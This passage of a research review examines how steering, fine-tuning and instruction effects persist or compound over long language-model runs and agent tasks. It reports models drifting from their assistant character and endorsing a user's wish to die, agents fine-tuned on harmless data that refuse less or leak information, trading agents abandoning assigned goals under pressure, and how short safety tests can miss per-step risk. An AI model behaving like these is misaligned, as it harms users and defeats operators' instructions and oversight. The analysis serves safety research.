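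The remaining 0.9% is about 22 tokens per answer, and any of these could occasionally change to a different word when the model generates freely. Still, the altered states had very little effect compared with the direct effect at the paragraph breaks.

### Whether repeated edits amplify each other

Paragraph breaks made up only about 3–5% of the tokens in Vitenko's fading test, whereas Xenos and colleagues steered every token the model wrote. This difference could matter because an attention head outputs a weighted average of tokens' stored values. Suppose steering shifts the stored value of each steered token by the same amount. The head's output then shifts by that amount times the share of attention that goes to steered tokens. If attention is spread evenly and 4% of the tokens are steered, the output at a later token shifts by 4% of that amount. If the model wrote 90% of the context and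 the developer steered every token it wrote, the output shifts by 90% of that amount, and the program also adds the steering vector to the later token directly.

The build-up in this calculation is limited because the share can't exceed 100%, and it would be mostly complete by the end of the first 300-token reply. An altered activation affects only the layers above it, so on a fixed text the effect stops at the last layer. It can return to the lower layers only by changing which token the model samples. A decline that continues for 20 turns therefore probably involves the text as well as the cache. This conclusion has not been measured, and the calculation behind it ignores changes to the keys, which redirect attention. It also assumes even attention, while real attention is far from even.

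Belitsky and colleagues claim that per-step steering amplifies itself. They support this with an explanation of how changes spread and a test of different steering strengths and layers in a small Llama model. The test shows how sensitive ordinary steering is to its settings, but it doesn't measure whether the effect grows from one token to the next. Outputs with their one-off cache edit averaged only about 225 to 330 tokens.

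Belitsky and colleagues' method adds one vector to the stored keys and another to the stored values of a single token at the end of the prompt, at every layer. Generation then continues with no further changes. The method usually gave more accurate answers than ordinary steering on four reasoning benchmarks, and it added almost no running time, whereas ordinary steering added roughly 5 milliseconds per token. But even this single edit can cause looping. When they used it to impose a "strategy, then solution" format on a 360-million-parameter model, half of the outputs kept repeating the word "Strategy:". They attributed this to excessive steering strength, since they hadn't tuned the settings for each format.

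By the same calculation, the direct influence of a one-off edit should shrink as the text gets longer, because the altered token receives a shrinking share of the attention. If the effect lasts for thousands of tokens, either the model keeps attending to that token or the text generated since the edit is sustaining the effect.

### How few tokens are enough

Zhu and Zhu tested how much of the effect remains when steering stops after one or five tokens instead of continuing for the whole output. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment, being polite, and giving a mathematical answer either in a box or in plain text. They also measured how well the models still answered knowledge or mathematics questions.

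Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control and reduced capability less than steering throughout, though steering throughout gave stronger control in some cases. Methods that gradually reduce the steering strength or adapt it to each token were not consistently better than short steering on both control and capability. In OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix increased control slightly and reduced capability more.

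Greater strength can partly make up for a shorter duration. If $\lambda$ is the strength used on a set of tokens $S$, Zhu and Zhu show that a single token $j$ has approximately the same effect on an attention head at strength

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that token $i$ receives before steering. With 128 tokens steered at a strength of 0.1 and equal attention to each, one token would need a strength of 12.8. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the closest match of those they tried. The formula takes the rest of the context as fixed, though, so it doesn't predict how the model will behave as it writes new text.

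Steering a single token can be enough to produce a sustained refusal. Zhu and Zhu steered the last token of a prompt that asked for instructions to make a dangerous drug. The model wrote "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. An unsteered model would probably also keep refusing after "Sorry", so the text alone could explain why the refusal continued.

The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way, because the model writes out its reasoning before formatting the answer. The altered prompt token may still influence the end of the answer through the cache, or it may change the reasoning, which then leads to a different ending. Zhu and Zhu leave both possibilities open. In both cases, the effect on a run depends on more than the number of steps the developer changed.

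### Side effects

A vector can have a steady effect on its target and still change other aspects of a long run. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours each, and had a judge model score 67 behaviours in every response. Each vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, measured across the widest range of strengths at which the text remained intact. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

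Many of the side effects follow one pattern, making the model either more elaborate or more terse. Others are hard to guess. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the directions of the two vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because their similarity is the same in either order. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector's effect spreads through the later layers. They correctly forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases their method flagged. They scored individual responses, so it is unknown whether these side effects grow during a conversation.

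Vitenko's results show how a side effect could matter more in longer work. The vector reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a harder set, MATH-500, the drop grew from zero at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest, and on competition problems it was 7.0 points. Random vectors didn't reduce accuracy on MATH-500. Vitenko also examined episodes of doubt in the model's unsteered reasoning on training problems. About 1.8% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one and 41% left a right answer unchanged, and the vector suppresses both kinds.

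In the two-state chain, a vector that stops a model from checking its work lowers the recovery rate. The vector's effect on the outcome can then grow with the length of the task, since more mistakes remain uncorrected, even if its effect on each paragraph is constant. Vitenko's data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because harder problems differ in more than length and steering may have harmed the reasoning in other ways. Vitenko also tried steering less when a classifier predicted that a useful check was about to start. This saved fewer tokens and preserved no more accuracy than skipping the same share of paragraph breaks at random.

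### Steering that holds a model in place

A per-step intervention can also reduce drift that would otherwise occur. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far chat models depart from their usual helpful-assistant character during a conversation. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activation for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the activation of the model acting as itself, which gave a direction they called the Assistant Axis. An activation's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model currently is.

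Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed near their usual position when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The models were unmodified and had no system prompt, so the drift came from the conversation itself. In a separate two-turn test, models that were further from the assistant end after the first turn tended to give more harmful answers in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

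Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, so the drift seems to have had little momentum of its own. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The drift can still be harmful, because the user's messages respond to the model's earlier replies, and the two can lead each other further away. But the model can also recover. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of an insider-trading broker and gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary practical questions, it moved back towards its usual position, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

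To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it and $\tau$ is a threshold. If the position is above the threshold, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to the threshold. With $\tau = 5$, for example, capping adds 2 units along the axis to an activation at position 3 and nothing to one at position 6, while ordinary steering would add the same amount to both. Capping works like the selective methods of Herbster and colleagues, which also leave an activation alone when it is already on the right side.

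Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, close to the model's average when acting as itself. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of general ability. They selected the settings using these same tests, so the results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

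They also replayed whole conversations with the same user messages and capping turned on. In one conversation, Qwen without capping encouraged a user who believed they were awakening an artificial mind, and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it discussed the question more cautiously and didn't reinforce the belief. In other conversations, the uncapped models encouraged isolated and distressed users to withdraw further, and in one case endorsed a user's wish to die. The capped models recognised the distress or suggested contact with other people.

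The replay is partly free running, because the model's own replies feed back into the context, and partly teacher-forced, because the user's messages are fixed. Even after a more sensible answer, the user continues as if the model had agreed. Lu and colleagues say that this didn't badly disrupt the conversations. The fixed messages make the test harder in one respect, because they keep pushing the model to drift. But the replay can't show how a real user would have responded, and a handful of conversations is too few to establish how often capping works.

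The broker conversation also gives some evidence of how the effect carries forward. With capping, the model's position no longer fell early on. Lu and colleagues read that position from a middle layer, while the cap acts only on later layers. If they measured the capped run in the same way, the change must have come through the text, because an altered cache can't affect the layers below the edit.

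None of these experiments tests a steered agent over hundreds of tool calls. The two that measure how the effect of steering varies with position in a long output both stop at about 6,000 tokens, and Lu and colleagues' drift conversations end after 15 turns. An agent's context would also differ from a chat's because file contents and command results would take up a large share of it. If a developer steered only the tokens that the agent writes, steered tokens would make up a smaller share of the context than in a chat, which might limit any build-up in the cache. But this would not protect against lasting mistakes such as a bad edit to a file.

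## Experiments: fine-tuning and small numerical changes

A small change to a model's weights can barely affect its results on a test of single predictions but still determine how a long run ends. The clearest demonstration comes from robot control. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert controller (behavioural cloning) for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns a reward for walking. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with one action per step. They made the task as easy as they could. The expert always took the same action in the same state, and the networks learned from 1,000 complete expert runs and were flexible enough to represent the expert's policy.

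The cloning loss, which measures how well a network predicts the expert's next action on the expert's own runs, fell smoothly during training. But the reward the network earned when it controlled the robot fluctuated sharply, sometimes from one weight update to the next. For one transformer, the reward varied by 0.56 during the middle half of training, on a scale where the expert scores about 1.

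Block and colleagues then took a network that walked well and moved its weights by tiny amounts in the directions of two ordinary training updates. At each point they measured the cloning loss and the average reward over 20 runs. The loss changed smoothly, but the reward jumped between high and low values at neighbouring points, so a developer could not have told the good networks from the bad ones by the loss alone.

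A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot is slightly off balance by an amount $x$, and the learner's actions are wrong by a small fraction $\delta$ of that amount, so that

$$x_{t+1} = (1+\delta)\,x_t$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the imbalance grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. With $\delta = -0.01$, it almost vanishes. A squared-error loss gives both controllers the same score. Block and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the lost reward can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This is consistent with the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound for cloning, which depends on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's and assumes a limit on the penalty at each step. A controller with continuous actions differs slightly from the expert at almost every step.

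### Averaging the weights

Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training setup. Larger networks, standard regularisation and an unlimited supply of new expert runs did not remove the swings. Much larger batches of data and faster reductions in the learning rate (the size of each update) did help, but at a considerable cost in computation or training speed. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

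$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Here $\theta$ is the current set of weights, $\tilde\theta$ is the average and $\gamma$ is a small number. Each update contains random noise from its batch of data, and averaging cancels much of this noise. In the transformer whose reward had varied by 0.56, averaging reduced the variation to 0.10. The final cloning loss was 0.013 with or without averaging, so the loss did not reflect this improvement.

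Even without averaging, the swings also faded as the learning rate fell to zero, and most of the Walker2d networks trained on plenty of data ended up matching the expert. This fits with what Foster, Block and Misra later found, that trained clones did not fall further behind their experts on longer runs. The effect also depends on the task, since the reward varied by only 0.03 when the same kinds of network controlled a simulated humanoid. A tiny weight change is therefore dangerous only if the system the network controls amplifies the resulting errors.

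### The same test on short stories

The same paper's evidence for language models is much weaker. Block and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models. At three stages of training, they saved the model after every update and had each version complete the openings of 1,000 stories, always choosing the most probable token.

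Consecutive versions of the model often wrote different stories, even though the loss barely changed between updates. Shortly after update 5,000, 89% of completions differed from one version to the next, and shortly after update 15,000, 53% did. In one story, a boy and his dog fight over a ball until the boy's mother intervenes. A few updates later, the model continued the same opening differently: the ball falls into a pit and a frog brings it back.

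However, any difference in wording counted as a disagreement, and nobody graded the stories. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can switch which one is more likely, and the rest of the text follows from the new word. With ordinary random sampling, even an unchanged model would write a different story each time. The experiment shows that texts diverge easily, but not that they get worse or move steadily in any direction.

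Weight averaging reduced the disagreements to 5% at the earlier stage and 1% at the later one. This is less impressive than the robot result because averaged weights change much less at each update, so consecutive versions are bound to be more alike. The robot experiment instead measured quality independently, using the reward. Block and colleagues say that averaging also seemed to help when they fine-tuned pretrained language models, but their tests of this were limited and informal.

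### One set of weights in two programs

Reinforcement learning provides a natural experiment with even smaller changes. One program, the inference engine, generates answers quickly, and another, the training engine, computes the weight updates. Both load the same weights but add numbers in different orders. Because computers round the result of each addition, the engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token in the same context.

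*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The inference engine produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The training engine gave most of these tokens nearly the same probability, but it would have produced a colon and a line break instead of "that". In training runs with a smaller Qwen3 model, the average difference in log-probability between the engines was small, but it reached about 1.0 for some tokens, so one engine gave those tokens about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

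To test whether such differences matter, the paper introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. It compares VeXact with vLLM, a widely used inference engine, in otherwise identical training runs on mathematics problems. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run improved at first but began to deteriorate after update 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a competition test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534.

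A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the common algorithm GRPO also stayed stable with VeXact, at a reward of about 0.93. With vLLM, the outcome depended on which engine supplied the old probabilities that GRPO uses to measure how much the model has changed. When the training engine recomputed them, the reward fell to about 0.40 by update 650, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after update 1,665. When the inference engine supplied them, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely.

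Trainers commonly monitor estimates of the KL divergence between the updated model and the version that generated the answers as a warning sign. In the run that collapsed, these estimates stayed close to those of the stable run for the first 700 updates, although the reward was already falling. Because the estimates were averages, they did not show a consistent bias in how the updates treated good and bad answers.

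Here the feedback occurs during training, so each step is a weight update rather than a token. Each update is slightly misdirected, and the altered weights generate the next answers, which determine the next update. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so moving it to different software could change its answers but would not start this loop.

### Whether precision or optimisation is to blame

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the optimisation is the real problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, and its accuracy collapsed around update 300, as the mismatch between the engines rose. Switching to a number format with finer rounding did not prevent the collapse. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low, which suggests that the mismatch is not only a fixed amount of rounding noise.

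A tenfold cut from the start also slows learning, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that could trigger a later reduction. At around update 100, the average answer had suddenly grown from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that the error in the training signal is at most

$$C\,T^2$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $C$ depends on the mismatch per token. Tripling the length therefore allows up to nine times the error, although the actual increase may be much smaller. Halving the learning rate every 204 updates, down to a tenth of its initial value, kept training stable. Halving it every 250 updates only delayed the collapse.

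These results conflict less than the competing explanations do. Removing the mismatch keeps training stable, but making the updates smaller can also keep it stable with the mismatch still in place. The collapse may need both a numerical error and updates large enough to amplify it. The test with finer rounding doesn't rule out a numerical cause, because it reduces the mismatch without eliminating it. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that training moves the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects.

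More recent experiments help to separate a constant error from one that feeds on itself. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems in which the inference engine also keeps using old weights while training continues. They split the mismatch for each token into two parts:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} - \log q = (\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}) + (\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q)$$

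Here $q$ is the probability in the inference engine, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities in the training engine with the old and new weights. The first bracketed term is the lag from outdated weights, and the second is the numerical error.

With weights compressed to 8 bits, the numerical error stayed at about 0.02 per token through 40 updates, while the lag grew about a hundredfold because it distorted each update, which in turn increased the next lag. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 46.5% on arithmetic puzzles under normal training. Without correction, it reached 26.4% with the numerical error and 0.2% with the lag. A correction that removes the constant part of the bias restored the score to 46.5% with the numerical error. With the lag, the same correction gave only 12.2%, and the best method reached 32.0%.

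This supports the view that feedback matters more than the initial size of an error. It doesn't settle the dispute, though, because the runs stopped at 40 updates and Zhang and colleagues saw collapse at around 300. The numerical error might also have started to grow in a longer run.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that the mismatch matters even when training doesn't collapse. An update can improve the model in the training engine without improving it in the inference engine, which runs the version users receive. Their method loads each updated model into the inference engine, estimates the difference, and restores the previous weights if the difference looks harmful.

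### Training agents on their own mistakes

Fine-tuning can also create errors because of where its training data come from. Developers often train a small agent by behavioural cloning on a stronger agent's successful runs, which contain few examples of how to continue after the small agent's own mistakes. DAgger supplies these examples by having the stronger agent correct the small agent's own runs.

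In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on software agents. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The training tasks came from 2,338 real software problems. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher was chosen less often as training went on. At every turn, the teacher also wrote the action it would have taken, and the student learned from those actions. In a variant, the student acted alone up to a certain turn and the teacher finished the run.

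The baselines included supervised fine-tuning on successful teacher runs; GRPO, which rewards the student only for the final result; and on-policy distillation, where the student always acts and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved, out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
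|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student solved 4.4 percentage points more tasks when trained with DAgger than with supervised fine-tuning, and the larger student solved 6.4 points more. If we treat the results as independent samples, each difference has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the gain is fairly convincing for the larger student and less so for the smaller one. The comparison with GRPO is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO trained on only 293 of the tasks.

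Li and colleagues also had the 4B students generate text on their own and measured their KL divergence from the teacher in the contexts they reached. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 per token, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's runs continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence that training on another model's trajectories can make a student less reliable in contexts produced by its own outputs.

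The evidence for compounding errors is more limited. These figures average over whole runs, so they don't show whether the student moved further from the teacher as a run got longer. Supervised fine-tuning also brought most of the improvement over the untrained models, despite its supposed weakness. On-policy distillation trains entirely on the student's own states, yet it beat supervised fine-tuning by only half a point with the 4B student. Li and colleagues suggest that weak students get stuck early, so the teacher gives feedback on runs that are already failing. DAgger partly avoids this because the teacher also acts on some of the turns, so its advantage may come partly from better training examples and not only from practice at recovering.

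### Safety after agentic fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) examines models trained on ordinary examples of web navigation and code generation. After Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fine-tuned on the code-generation examples, its success rate on one set of ordinary agent tasks rose by 33%. On RedCode-Exec, a test of harmful coding requests, its completion rate rose by 28% and its refusal rate fell by 17%.

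Some of the extra harm could reflect greater skill, since an agent that completes more tasks will also complete more harmful ones. But greater skill doesn't explain why the agent refuses less often. The paper finds that fine-tuning made the model much more likely to produce tokens that begin a task, so it started work where it would previously have refused. If so, the important change comes at the start of the run, and the later steps only carry out a task the agent has already accepted.

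*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studies the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 after fine-tuning on synthetic tool-use runs. In a scenario that gives the agent a goal and an opportunity to leak information, the original model leaked in 4.6% of cases. After training on an adversarial dataset, it leaked in about 24%, and filtering that dataset made no meaningful difference. Even training on runs generated to be harmless raised the rate to 15.5%. The paper concludes that the misalignment appears only in specific settings, so a safety test without those settings could miss it.

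We can't tell from a per-run percentage whether risk grows with the number of steps. A leak rate of 24% could come from one decision that goes wrong 24% of the time, or from 50 tool calls that each have a 0.55% chance of a leak. In the first case, a longer task would be no riskier unless it added another opportunity to leak. In the second, 200 calls would produce a leak in 67% of runs, even with the same risk per call.

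A model of the second kind could easily pass a short safety test. With a 0.55% risk per call, 100 one-step trials would have a 58% chance of finding no leak. Even a constant risk has more chances to cause harm in a longer task, so worse behaviour in long tasks doesn't prove that early errors make later ones more likely. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to record when each run first goes wrong, then compare the risk at early and late steps among runs that had behaved normally up to that point. The refusal results from Gemini suggest a change at the first step, but they come from tasks that were harmful from the start, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that accepts a harmless task and meets a chance to do harm a hundred tool calls later.

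## Experiments: how long system prompts and assigned goals hold

Models can become less likely to follow a system prompt over a long run. In Xenos and colleagues' topic test, the share of replies that followed the system prompt fell from 91% to 71% over 20 turns. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models assigned a character gradually became more like the same models without one. Researchers have proposed that the model may attend less to the instruction as the context grows, copy the pattern of its recent behaviour, or follow newer requests instead. They have also proposed that the harness may delete the instruction when it summarises a long history. A deletion should cause a sudden decline rather than the gradual one expected from fading attention.

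### Attention in a growing context

If a model attended equally to every token, a 200-token system prompt would receive 10% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) attributes the loss of instructions to attention decay and proposes split-softmax as a remedy, which raises the prompt's total share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 1% becomes 10%.

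*Style Amnesia* (2025) measured how much of its attention a speech model gave to an instruction to speak slowly. The share fell from 8.6% in the first reply to 1.7% in the second and 0.6% in the fourth, while the model followed such instructions less and less. This is weak evidence that the loss of attention caused the decline, because an instruction's share of attention tends to shrink as any conversation grows, whatever makes the model stop following it.

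Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's effect on the activations instead. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and tracked how far apart the activations were after $t$ tokens of that text. The difference shrank roughly as

$$t^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference falls to a quarter of its size when the text becomes ten times longer. The decline never stops, but most of it comes early.

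Xiang also changed the attention directly. Adding enough attention to cancel the dilution stopped the fading, at least in models early in training. A milder boost made models follow instructions more often, but made them repeat the instruction in their replies. These results support a causal role for attention. However, the measurements covered only about 2,000 tokens, and because the text was fixed, the prompt could not have an influence through the model's own words. Xiang also warns that attention weights can mislead, since models often attend heavily to tokens that carry little information.

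Fading attention can't easily explain why some instructions last much longer than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Later, the user asked for a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 always included the incident number but obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 37% at turn 13 and 33% at turn 16.

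Both rules came from the same file, so they were equally far back in the context. Gamage still attributes the decline to diluted attention. Another possibility is that the model was copying its own replies. Every reply with the incident number gives the next one an example to follow, while a reply without bullet points gives it no such visible example. Bullet points are also common in reports, so the ban had to overcome a stronger habit.

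The content of the added text mattered too. In the main experiment, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools. Two models also received neutral descriptions of similar length. In those models, the cloud-related content accounted for 62% to 100% of the extra violations. The decline isn't universal, since Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules in 363 trials.

### Newer requests

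In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow rules over 50-turn conversations with simulated users. The rules came from real conversations and included "Don't use any pronouns". When the user gave one rule in the first message and never changed it, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the drop was at most 12%. Some of the average decline could be due to models losing access to the rule, because the software used a sliding window when a conversation became too long for a model, and this can remove the first message.

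When the user replaced the rule every ten turns, accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so a long context didn't stop the models from following a recent instruction. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn, possibly because the history contained many replies written under other rules.

Accuracy dropped suddenly when the user added rules without removing the old ones, falling by an average of 63% as the user built up to three rules one at a time. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counted a reply as correct only if it followed every current rule. A model that follows each rule 85% of the time would follow all three only 61% of the time if its failures were independent. Even so, models did worse when three rules were introduced one by one than when three were introduced together.

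### Dialogue in which drift levels off

The main evidence for a stable level of drift comes from Dongre and colleagues, who measured the KL divergence between a model and a goal-consistent reference at each turn. In one test, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard or changing a flight. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range and sometimes fell slightly. In the other, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user increasingly asked for a chatty style and personal anecdotes. Over eight turns, the divergence fluctuated around 15 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 17.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

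Dongre and colleagues explain this as a balance between noise and a force that pulls the model back. They fit the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$. If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the stable level is $-a/b$. In the rewriting task without reminders, $b$ was −1.05 for the larger Llama and −1.43 for the smaller one.

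A slope near −1 can arise without a restoring force. Suppose the divergence at each turn, $D_t$, is a constant $\mu$ plus independent, zero-mean noise. The expected change is then $\mu - D_t$, which gives a slope of exactly −1 and a "stable level" equal to the average divergence. Each line was also fitted to only seven changes, and in a series that short even a random walk tends to produce a clearly negative slope. The absence of a visible upward trend is more informative than the slope.

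If the divergence at each turn is unrelated to the divergence at the previous turn, small departures won't compound. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that a chat model's position along the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest user message. But conversations of eight to ten turns can rule out only fast growth. If the decline in the 50-turn conversations was steady, only about a fifth of it would have occurred in the first ten turns, and that would be hard to see in such noisy data.

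Reminders also helped, though not consistently. When Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's alignment scores rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

A more general reason to expect a limit is that an instruction can lose no more than its whole effect. If nothing else pushes the model away, its behaviour should settle at what it would have been without the instruction. The persona results fit this, because the models moved towards their no-persona behaviour. The limit isn't necessarily safe, though. If the instruction was the only thing stopping an agent from deleting files, an agent that reaches the limit will delete them. Pressure from users or from the agent's own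 history can also push its behaviour past this limit.

### Goal drift in a trading agent

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep an assigned goal while other people argue for a different one. The agent manages a simulated investment fund, and each step is one trading quarter in which it reads news, checks prices and buys or sells shares. The system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every share that serves one of these goals works against the other.

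The pressure comes from news articles, emails from stakeholders and distracting technical questions. For example, a pension fund might complain that the focus on emissions is costing its members money. Nobody directly tells the agent to change its goal. Once it departs from the goal, it also receives articles praising its new strategy.

To score drift, Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that went into goal-aligned shares in the baseline and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure, the score is

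$$\max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in aligned shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

With a system prompt that merely stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. With the profit goal, the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the smaller models in their families. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. Some of the drift under the first prompt may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager might well be expected to consider stakeholders' wishes.

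In the harder test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, then return to minimising emissions when the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. In the hardest version, however, it often failed to sell those it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction.

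To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower and rose only slightly with the message's length, so distance from the system prompt explains little of the drift. In another test, they erased the history but kept the portfolio and the system prompt. The drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase, which points to the history as the cause.

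To test whether agents were copying patterns in their history, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier messages with random strings. Agents did worse the more random strings they saw, and those that had drifted most in the main test were generally the most affected. They call this evidence "only suggestive" because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Also, an agent that starts writing gibberish gets a high drift score even if it isn't pursuing the competing goal.

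### Inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a score that can return to zero:

$$\mathrm{GD}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

Here $A_t$ is the money in shares that fit the goal, $M_t$ is the money in shares that conflict with it, and $B_t$ is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in shares that fit the goal and 1 if it is all in shares that conflict with it. During 30 steps of pressure, every newer model's score stayed at about 0, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

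The newer models then received the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and continued it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

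Menon and colleagues ran the closest test so far of whether a departure from a goal sustains itself. Recovery can't be observed in a model that stays on track, so they plant a departure in the model's history, much as Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers, and keep the original goal in the system prompt. If a model doesn't drift on its own history but drifts on the planted one, the planted history must have influenced it. In the two-state chain, such a model would have a very low error rate and a low recovery rate.

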